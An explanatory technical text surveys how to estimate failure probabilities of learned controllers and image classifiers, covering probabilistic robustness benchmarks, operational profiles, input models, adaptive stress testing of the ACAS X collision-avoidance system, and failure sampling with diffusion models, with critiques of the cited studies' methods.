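The figures below are for one medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise changes each one by a random amount up to the stated limit. The attack's limit is about 0.03. The hybrid method searches for an attack surrounded by the largest possible region of other inputs that cause errors, then trains the network on that attack.

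| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

Adversarial training gave higher PR than either method designed for random perturbations, and its lead grew with the noise. It was also ten times slower than ordinary training and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern across the benchmark and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve PR. Developers who care only about random disturbances therefore have some reason not to dismiss worst-case research.

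The table also has an example of a weak attack. The CVaR network got 33% of images right under a different attack with the same number of steps, but none under the one shown.

The claim that adversarial training improves PR "for free" needs a qualification. PRBench calculates PR only over images that the network classifies correctly before any noise, so that a network gets no credit for being steadily wrong. As a result, the images that adversarial training causes a network to misclassify drop out of the PR figures. Multiplying accuracy by PR puts them back, and gives the share of all noisy test images for which the network is right both before and after the noise:

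- With noise up to 0.03, the share is 92.6% after ordinary training and 83.5% after adversarial training.
- With noise up to 0.12, it is 44.6% after ordinary training and 79.5% after adversarial training.

Adversarial training therefore does better under heavy noise and worse under light noise. The type of training noise also matters. A network trained on normally distributed noise matched adversarial training at 0.12, with a share of 79.6%, and classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly. For the largest network in the benchmark, which was pre-trained on other images, even ordinary training did slightly better than adversarial training at 0.12 (86.7% against 85.6%). A developer who expects mild noise, or who can start from a large pre-trained network, may lose more from adversarial training than the PR figures suggest.

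These tests also provide little information about rare errors. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image, and a network that gets all 100 right could still have an error rate of 3% on that image. Measuring much rarer errors requires other methods, such as the multilevel splitting that Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks.

### Trading one measure for the other

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to raise PR further by changing the attack used in training. For each training image, their method starts from random noise and takes 100 small steps. Each step adds a little noise, then moves the image in a direction that raises the network's loss while keeping the image near the original. The result is roughly a random draw from the images that are both close to the original and badly classified, instead of the single worst one. The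 method then gives slightly less weight to the images with the highest loss.

The theory behind it is a guarantee that links loss to PR. The loss for one image is −ln(c), where c is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When the network is wrong, c is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over random perturbations is m, then at most a share m/0.69 of them can be errors, and

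PR ≥ 1 − m/0.69.

For example, an average loss of 0.007 guarantees a PR of about 99%. The paper's theorem generalizes this argument. But training on random noise already reduces m directly, so the guarantee alone is no reason to prefer the new method.

On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network as in the table above but much heavier noise (scale 0.2), the new method reached a PR of 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same, at 82.4% and 82.0%. Accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, a 13-point loss described in the paper as "nominal". On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the new method used a larger network and raised PR from 59.0% to 67.1%, while accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. The best older method had already reached a PR of 66.5% on that dataset.

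The paper's suggestion that the weighting explains the improvement is doubtful. With the setting used in the experiments, an image with a loss of 10 keeps 99% of the weight of an image with a loss of zero. Removing the weights lowered PR by three points for the larger network on CIFAR-100 but made no difference for the smaller one. Such small differences in weight can hardly account for the three-point drop, which may reflect variation between training runs. The new way of generating attacks seems more likely to explain most of the improvement.

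PR and accuracy under attack moved in opposite directions here. If the errors around each image formed a half-space, the two would rise and fall together, because a lower error rate in noise would mean that the nearest error was farther away. The heavy noise reaches much farther from the image than the attack does, so the two tests cover different parts of the failure set. Developers who choose a training method by its PR alone could therefore make a network easier to attack without noticing.

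These results don't show that a controller would benefit in the same way. The classifiers each classified a single image, outside any control loop, and the noise changed every pixel independently, unlike fog or low sun. In Lechner and colleagues' driving experiments, adversarially trained networks left the road on unaltered images, so more consistent answers under pixel noise would not have made them safe. To compare training methods for a controller, a developer would have to estimate the failure probability of whole runs, with disturbances drawn from a model of the roads or runways where the controller will operate.

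## Estimating which inputs and violations are likely in deployment

A developer can build an input model for roads or runways from several kinds of evidence. Operating logs show how often a fleet's vehicles drove in rain or had a sensor fail. Recorded traffic shows how hard other drivers brake and how much room they leave when they merge. To measure sensor error, engineers can mount a more accurate instrument beside the sensor and record how much their readings differ. For events too rare to appear in any of these records, they have to ask experts for an estimate.

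All of these sources have limitations. Traffic recordings contain few near-collisions, and people may drive differently around a truck with nobody in the cab. Logs cover only the vehicles and routes a company already uses. An expert may know which of two rare events is more common and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often each happens.

Camera images need a further step because nobody can write down a probability for every pattern of pixels. Testers can use a *generative model*, a network that learns from recorded images to produce new ones. Katz and colleagues trained one for the taxiing aircraft. It turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few random numbers, into a runway image, so the tester needs a distribution only for these few inputs. But the generated images vary only about as much as the recorded ones, so a model trained on summer recordings will not produce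 images of a snowy runway.

Where possible, the input model should describe disturbances rather than the images the controller receives, because a retrained controller steers differently, so its camera takes different pictures.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers worked on this problem long before anyone tested learned controllers. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to estimate how people will use a system and to divide development effort accordingly. An *operational profile* lists the system's operations and the probability of each. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of a profile for a telephone service, in which answered voice calls without a pager made up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. If a team tests operations in proportion to their use, the most common ones will have had the most testing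 even if time runs out.

Different customers can have very different profiles, as users of language models do. *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability* (Juhlin, 1992) split each profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, to reduce the variety of customers to a set of test environments that a company could build. For trucks, the configuration profile might cover the sensors and the region, and the usage profile the routes, loads and hours of driving.

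A usage profile can change which bugs are worth finding. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, analysed a hypothetical program with two modules. One has 40 defects and accounts for 20% of use, and the other has 50 defects and accounts for 80%. If a tester with time for 40 tests tries to remove as many defects as possible, the program has a 47% chance of completing a period of use without failure. Choosing the tests to maximise that chance raises it to 54%.

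In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to neural networks. They cite a finding that in some conventional software, about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, and they consider it unwise to spend a whole test budget on such bugs. But in a fleet of 10,000 trucks, a failure that each truck would have once in 5,000 years will happen about twice a year.

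They also warn against treating a training set as a profile. Developers usually balance training data, with plenty of examples of every category, however rare, so that the network does well on all of them.

### Adding up the kinds of violation

A profile for a controller can start from the input violations it is likely to meet. Suppose that every run contains exactly one kind of violation, V₁ to Vₖ, or none, which counts as V₀. The failure probability is then a sum with one term for each kind:

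P(F) = P(V₀)P(F | V₀) + P(V₁)P(F | V₁) + … + P(Vₖ)P(F | Vₖ).

Here P(F | Vᵢ) is the probability that a run with violation Vᵢ ends in failure. If two violations can occur in the same run, their combination needs its own term.

The figures below are invented, for a truck with three possible violations.

| Violation | Probability per run | Probability of failure given the violation | Contribution to P(F) |
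|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor dropout | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Glare | 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Deliberate tampering | 1 in 100 million | 0.9 | 0.0009 in 100,000 |

If the developers ranked the violations by how often each one leads to failure, tampering would come first and glare last. But dropout accounts for 60% of failures, glare for 40%, and tampering for about 0.02%. Halving the probability of failure in glare would prevent about 1,100 times as many failures as making the truck immune to tampering.

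Together, the three violations contribute 5 in 100,000 to the overall failure probability, but the total must also include failures in runs without any violation. If one in 100,000 of those runs fails, they add almost another 1 in 100,000, which a developer who studied only violations would miss.

The sum also reduces the number of simulated runs needed. The tester can take the probability of a dropout from operating logs and measure its effect by simulating a dropout in every run. A thousand such runs are enough to estimate the 0.3 to within about 3 percentage points. The tester would have to simulate 10 million runs to see a thousand dropouts at their natural rate.

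The probability of tampering is the least reliable number in the table. The causes of dropouts and glare change slowly, so past rates are some guide to future ones. Tampering depends on what people decide to do, and its probability could jump overnight if someone publishes an easy method. At 1 in 30,000 runs, tampering would contribute as much as dropouts. Zhao and colleagues leave attackers out of their method because a distribution over inputs predicts attackers' behaviour poorly.

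### Dividing the input space into cells

Instead of a few kinds of violation, a tester can divide the whole input space into small cells and add up over those. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed this method for classifiers. It estimates λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

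λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The cell's probabilistic robustness is 1 − λᵢ.

Their main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green lights. The method has five steps:

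1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller than that. Cells with sides of 0.004 give a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells, and each cell should contain only one true label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every data point and averaging the curves. The density at the centre of the cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ.
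3. Decide the correct label for each cell. A cell with data points takes their label. If its data points disagree, the whole cell counts as an error. If it has no data points, it takes the label that the network itself gives to most random points in the cell.
4. Draw random points from the cell, all equally likely, and count the share that the network gets wrong. This is λᵢ.
5. Multiply and add. The uncertainties in the two sets of estimates, treated as independent, combine into an upper bound on λ.

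Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to two more sets of points and, with some shortcuts, to two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by use (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
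| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use raises the error rate because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. On MNIST, weighting lowers the error rate to about a third of its unweighted value.

The low estimates in the first two rows are suspicious. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample of actual use, which would make the error on test data itself an estimate of λ. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the test error and their estimates to the robustness of the networks. Step 3 could also explain it. In an empty cell where the network is mostly wrong, the vote treats the wrong answer as correct, so most of the errors are not counted. The gap is tenfold for the sparse data, where empty cells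 should matter most, and much smaller for the dense data.

The upper bounds do not cover this kind of mistake. For the Siemens example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The results list 0.000004 as a variance, but the bound is this close to the estimate only if that number is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%.

### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 62,500 cells and an eight-dimensional grid has about 15 billion billion. A small colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

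For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and approximately reconstructs the image from them. They used 8 numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10 to estimate how common each kind of image was, then tested only the most common cells. CIFAR-10 still required testing 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, which would take one computer about 43 hours. They gave no upper bound for either dataset.

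In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the amount of testing by sampling regions at random around recorded images. They then averaged the error rates, weighting each region by its estimated probability of use. This appears to count frequency twice. If the recorded images are a fair sample of use, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, so a plain average would be correct.

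Dong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the error estimate for the underwater vehicle. On the ground vehicle, it reduced the detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, from 0.98 to 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable even if it is more robust.

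A misclassification does not always lead to an accident, so they link the two with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces how errors in components combine into an accident. In one branch, the underwater vehicle misclassifies an object it should inspect, which throws off its path planning, and it gets too close to the object. With a probability for every event in the tree, engineers can calculate how often the accident will happen. But λ treats successive inputs as independent, even though a network that misreads a pipe in one camera frame will probably misread it in the next.

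### When the input model is wrong

Even a small mistake in an input model can greatly change a failure probability. Controller A's failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000 assumes that the distance error e₁ has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 1.2, A's limit of 4 is only 3.33 standard deviations away, and the failure probability is 43 in 100,000, about 13.5 times as high. Controller B's failures lie closer to the centre, so its failure probability increases by a factor of only 3.3.

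A tester could easily make a mistake of this size. Suppose 50 measurements of e₁ have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.84 to 1.25. Across that interval, A's failure probability rises from about 1 in a million to about 7 in 10,000.

Mistakes about how often common events occur usually matter less. In another example from Cao and colleagues, users spend 50% of their time in one module of a program, but the tester believes it is 62% and plans the tests accordingly. The program's expected reliability is then 3.4% lower than it could have been. Reliability in this example is a weighted average over the modules, so an error in the weights changes it only moderately. The probability in the tail of a bell curve is more sensitive to error because it falls faster than exponentially.

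### Errors that last

The simplest input model treats disturbances at different time steps as independent, but dirt on a lens or a badly mounted sensor causes the same error in every reading.

Whether errors are independent matters most for controllers that fail only when an error persists. Suppose a controller fails if the average of 25 successive errors exceeds 1, and each error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. If all 25 errors are identical, the failure probability is 16%.

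Many real errors fall between these extremes, and a common model for them is

eₜ₊₁ = ρeₜ + √(1 − ρ²) zₜ,

where zₜ is fresh normal noise and ρ is the correlation between one error and the next. With ρ = 0.9, the failure probability in the example is about 8%. A histogram of the individual errors would look the same in all three cases, so engineers need recordings of whole sequences to estimate ρ.

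### Beyond the largest recorded error

Even a large log can contain few or no rare errors. If e₁ follows a standard normal distribution, a log of 10,000 independent readings will probably contain no error above 4. Estimating controller A's failure probability by counting such errors would then give zero.

Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

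P(e > x) = P(e > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s measures how far errors typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. When it is positive, very large errors are more common, and when it is negative, the errors have an upper limit.

With a threshold of 2, about 228 of the 10,000 readings exceed it, by 0.37 on average. The extrapolated probability of an error above 4 depends heavily on the shape:

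| Shape ξ | P(e₁ > 4) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 11 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 21 in 100,000 |

With 228 readings, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so a tester could hardly distinguish these three shapes from the data. The tester would still learn that the probability is probably between a few and a few tens in 100,000, which is a much better estimate than zero.

Extrapolation also assumes that the largest errors have the same cause as the moderately large ones. If a loose cable occasionally produces a reading of 50, more data about ordinary noise won't help predict it. Such a fault needs its own term in the sum over violations.

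### Use that changes after release

An accurate input model can go out of date. If the invented truck fleet moves to sunnier routes and glare becomes three times as common, glare's contribution rises from 2 to 6 in 100,000 and exceeds that of sensor dropouts. The developers can update the sum without new simulations if glare on the new routes is no more dangerous than before.

Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo point out in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* that engineers usually assess reliability for one specific operational profile. Zhao and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from live data and adding a detector for sudden changes. This takes less work than it may seem, because engineers can estimate how common each kind of input is without labelling the data.

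For conventional software, *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* (2001) proposes a simpler correction, a calibration factor for the mismatch between test and field environments. For example, if earlier releases failed twice as often in use as in testing, the team could double its forecast for the next one. The developers of a safety-critical controller may have too few field failures to estimate such a factor.

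### A distribution that bounds the sensor's specification

A tester who doesn't know the true distribution can choose a deliberately pessimistic one. Researchers who tested a commercial truck (described in the next section) used a distribution that bounds the sensor's specification. For example, if the specification limits the standard deviation to 1.2, the tester can use 1.2 in every test.

When the true value is 1, this makes A's estimated failure probability 13.5 times too high. Because of this error, the developers may reject a good controller, but they won't accept a bad one. The density of the narrower bell curve is never more than 1.2 times that of the wider one, so the true failure probability is at most 1.2 times the estimate for failure sets of any shape.

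Assuming an even wider distribution is not always more cautious. B's estimated failure probability rises until the standard deviation of e₁ reaches 3, then falls. At a standard deviation of 10, it is less than half its peak, because most of the probability has moved to large errors that B handles safely. A specification that limits only the size of errors also does not limit how long they last, and a tester who assumes independence can still greatly underestimate the failure probability.

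### The lowest robustness over a set of distributions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set of them. Their measure, NPPR, is the lowest probabilistic robustness (PR) that any distribution in the set Ω gives:

NPPR(x) = min P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from ω, over all ω in Ω.

Cao and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to software. In their two-module example, the tester knows only that users spend between 48% and 62% of their time in the first module. Choosing the tests that do best under the least favourable usage profile loses 0.8% of the achievable reliability, whereas wrongly guessing 62% loses 3.4%. Wrongly guessing 56% loses only 0.7%, so the cautious plan mainly protects against large mistakes.

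For a single image, let worst-case robustness be 1 if no perturbation within the limit causes an error, and 0 otherwise. The three measures then always come in the same order:

worst-case robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ PR.

NPPR is the minimum over a set of distributions, so it can't exceed PR as long as the set includes the distribution used to compute PR. It also can't be lower than worst-case robustness, which is either 0 or 1. If worst-case robustness is 0, this holds because 0 is the lowest possible value. If it is 1, no perturbation causes an error, so every distribution gives 1 and NPPR is 1 too.

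How far NPPR falls below PR depends on the set of distributions. Suppose the set contains every distribution on a disc of radius 3.5 around (0, 0). One puts all its probability on (3, 0), where controller B always fails, so B's NPPR is 0. A never fails inside the disc, so its NPPR is 1. An unrestricted set therefore gives the same result as the worst-case test at ε = 3.5. If the set contains only normal distributions in which the standard deviation of e₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the highest failure probability is 43 in 100,000 for A and 0.2 in 100,000 for B, so B is again the safer controller.

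For an image classifier, the set of distributions is too large to check one by one, so Wang and colleagues search it. They describe the perturbations with a mixture of up to 12 bell curves over coarse patterns that they enlarge to image size. Gradient steps adjust each curve's position, width and weight to increase the classifier's errors, and a final step keeps every pixel change within the limit. They then draw perturbations from the finished mixture and count the errors on test images.

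The figures below are for ResNet18, one of their four networks, with changes of up to 16 steps on a 255-step scale. They cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Dataset | PR, uniform noise | NPPR | Accuracy under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.2% | 53.2% | 0.5% |

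NPPR fell between the other two measures for all 12 combinations of network and dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network that looked 95% robust under uniform noise misclassified almost half of the images under the least favourable distribution the search found. A stronger collection of attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every case.

The search may miss the true minimum, though, and the estimate is then too high, which makes the network look safer than it is. This happened on CIFAR-10. Distributions that can adapt to each image include those that ignore it, so their minimum can't be higher, yet the search reported 84.2% when distributions could adapt and 73.3% when they couldn't. Similarly, distributions that depended only on the image's label gave 64.9%, but the search behind the table, which could use both the image and its label, gave 76.3%.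 The published figures are therefore not lower bounds on how the networks would do under an unknown distribution.

The results also depend on how flexible the set is. In the setting used for the table, the CIFAR-10 figure fell from 78.6% with three bell curves to 76.3% with seven and 73.1% with twelve. Nothing about a camera determines how many curves to allow. With NPPR, the tester doesn't have to choose one distribution, but someone still has to justify the set with measurements. Fifty readings of e₁ are enough to rule out a standard deviation of 2 but not one of 1.2.

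## Finding the likeliest failure

With an input model, even a rough one, a tester can rank failures by how likely they are and look for the one at the top, which is the sequence x in the failure set F that maximises p(x). Programs usually maximise the logarithm of the density instead, because for independent disturbances it turns a product into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ).

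If every disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, each term is a constant minus xₜ²/2, so the most likely failure is the failing sequence with the smallest sum of squares. For example, the controller that fails when the average of 25 successive errors exceeds 1 could fail from one error of just over 25 or from 25 errors of just over 1. The sum of squares is about 625 in the first case and 25 in the second, so the 25 small errors are far more likely.

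For controllers A and B, the sum of squares is the squared distance from (0, 0), so the likeliest failure is the one nearest that point. A's likeliest failure is at (4, 0), with density (1/2π) exp(−8). B's is at (2.99, 0), with density (1/2π) exp(−4.47), about 34 times as high. A is safer by this measure, although it fails about 57 times as often as B under the same input model.

### Adaptive stress testing

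When nobody can draw the failure set, the tester has to search for the likeliest failure in a simulator. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) gives this job to a reinforcement-learning agent, like the attackers in worst-case tests, but also rewards it for choosing likely disturbances:

1. The simulator starts each run from the same situation.
2. At each time step, the agent observes the simulation and picks the next disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading.
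3. The simulator moves on by one step, and the controller responds as it would in use. The agent receives a reward of log p(xₜ), so an ordinary disturbance costs it little and a freak one costs it a lot.
4. If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a bonus R. If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty d, usually the closest distance to a collision during the run.
5. Over many runs, the agent adjusts its choices to increase its total reward.

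A failing run's total reward is log p(x) + R. Because R is the same for every failure, the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. The penalty d is useful before the agent has found any failure, because it shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing.

The bonus R has to be large enough. With controller A, the most likely failure, (4, 0), gives the agent a total reward of R − 9.8. A harmless distance error of 1 gives it −5.3, made up of −2.3 for the disturbance and −3 for missing the failure boundary by 3. If R is below 4.5, the agent therefore gets its highest reward from a run that never fails.

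### Near-collisions between aircraft

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Ritchie Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent could not observe the whole simulation. At each step, the agent picked the seed for the simulator's random number generator instead of picking disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the agent could return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

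The agent used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores the seed sequences it has tried as a branching tree. At each branching point it follows the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n).

Here Q is the average reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has chosen that seed there, and c is a constant. The square root term favours rarely tried seeds. The search also adds new seeds as visits accumulate, up to about 25 at a point with 100 visits. When it leaves the known tree, it finishes the run with random seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later replaced the tree with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely and took less effort to find.

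In the aircraft study, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near-collision, defined as a breach of the 500-by-100-foot separation rule. The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, and found near-collisions in 25. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

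These percentages are not collision risks, because the two-aircraft encounters were drawn from starting positions already likely to lead to a near-collision, and the agent then chose the manoeuvres. The failures themselves are the useful results. In several of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after a pilot had received an instruction to climb but before the pilot acted on it. That pilot's aircraft was by then the lower one, so it climbed towards the other.

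Some encounters between three aircraft exposed a fault in the system's design. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three pilots to hold the same vertical rate, so the aircraft kept closing in without gaining any vertical separation. The density of one such run was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a run in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others. The search found the fault without any information about the system's internal workings, though the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

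Each search starts from a fixed position, so the density of a run doesn't account for how likely the aircraft were to get there. In one case, Lee and colleagues doubted whether aircraft would normally reach the starting position. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction. Pilots who have had an alert are less likely to swerve towards another aircraft, so the team judged failures involving such a swerve to be even rarer than the model predicted.

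They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the agent for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters for failures of ACAS X alone, then for failures of TCAS alone, and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs, from 10 encounters, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22 encounters. Large sampling studies also found ACAS X safer, with between 17% and 54% fewer near-collisions. But the counts of 28 and 39 don't measure the systems' relative risk, because they depend on how easily the search found each failure and how many similar runs it kept. The findings contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

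### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search for the most likely failure can return one that no controller could have prevented, and it can return the same failure repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found both problems with a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. In the most common type of collision, the car was not at fault. In one such run, the car slowed down correctly and the pedestrian walked into its side.

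They therefore counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. They judged this using *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal rules for who is to blame in a collision. The agent then found cases such as one where sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the agent more for failures that differed from those it had already found.

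Both changes make the results more useful to an engineer, but they also change the task. A search that rewards failures for being different may not find the likeliest one, and the blame rules need settings, such as how hard a car can be expected to brake.

### Sampling many failures

Instead of looking for one failure, a tester can draw many at random, in proportion to how likely they are. The distribution to draw from is

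p(x | F) = p(x)/P(F) for x in F, and 0 for every other x.

If 60% of a truck's failure probability comes from sensor dropouts and 40% from glare, about 60% of sampled failures will involve a dropout and 40% glare. A search for the single most likely failure may report only one of these causes, because its objective doesn't reward finding the other.

Plain sampling produces exactly this distribution if the tester throws away the safe runs, but if a controller fails once in a million runs, the tester needs about a million runs to find each failure. Faster methods start from known failures or near-failures and move towards others. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, did this for a neural network that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. They used gradients through the simulator and the network to move from one failing sequence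 to the next. About 98% of their samples were failures, compared with 0.3% under plain sampling. Falls in one direction required much less likely disturbances than falls in the other, which suggests that the network had learned to resist pushes unequally.

The faster method may, however, produce failures in the wrong proportions. Its failures had a mean log-likelihood of −24.7, compared with −18.4 for plain sampling, and the two means should agree if both methods draw from the same distribution. The faster method ran ten separate searches of equal length, so a search that settled among unlikely failures contributed as many samples as one that settled among likely ones.

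In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) use similar sampling to repair controllers. They argue that the single worst or most likely failure gives an incomplete picture, and that retraining on too narrow a set of failures makes a controller fit only those cases. Each repair changes how the controller can fail, so their method samples new failures after every round.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

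Many simulators do not supply gradients. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, therefore trained a *diffusion model* to produce disturbance sequences. Such a model learns from examples to which noise has been added little by little until nothing else remains. It learns to reverse the steps, and can then turn fresh noise into new examples. Their method, DiFS, needs only a simulator and a safety margin r for each run, such as the closest distance to another vehicle:

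1. Draw disturbance sequences from the input model, simulate them and record each run's margin.
2. Train the diffusion model on pairs of sequences and margins, so that a tester can request a sequence with a given margin.
3. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the recorded margins, for example the value that the worst 30% of runs fall below.
4. Request new sequences with margins between the threshold and failure, simulate them and record what margins they actually produce.
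5. Lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new margins, and retrain the model on the less safe sequences collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

The model learns from near-failures before it has many failures to train on. It also keeps examples from every region where the margin is small, whereas an agent that maximises one reward can abandon all but the region with the highest reward.

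To check the results, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 genuine failures per problem by plain sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, this took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then measured *coverage*, the share of genuine failures with at least one generated sample nearby. The table gives results for the lander and for a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. The cross-entropy method, a common alternative, fits a mixture of two bell curves to the failures.

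| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |
| | DiFS | 69% | 98% |

Delecki and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of simulations. AST's low coverage is expected, because it is rewarded for finding a single failure. The comparison still shows that a high failure rate does not guarantee a thorough search. On the lander, AST had the highest failure rate but covered almost none of the range of failures. DiFS's high coverage does not prove that it samples each type of failure in the right proportion, since a rare type could make up half of the samples without lowering coverage much. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found this kind of error in the cross-entropy method,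 which produced too many failures of a rare type and too few of some common ones.

### A commercial trucking planner

Most of these experiments used simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial system, a self-driving truck's planner. The team came from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics. The planner chooses a path using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises it, so it is not a learned controller. Because the methods treat the planner as a black box, they would work the same way on a neural network, but the failure rates might be very different.

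In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At each time step, the tester adds an error to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The errors follow a normal distribution that widens with distance. At 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. The distribution is an upper bound taken from a specification, not a measurement of the truck's sensors.

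Plain sampling from this distribution produced no collision in 2,000 runs. The noise could still cause collisions, since a standard textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of its runs in the same comparison. The team then trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each and evaluated them on 300 more.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Mean log-probability of collisions | Mean squared impact speed (m²/s²) |
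|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

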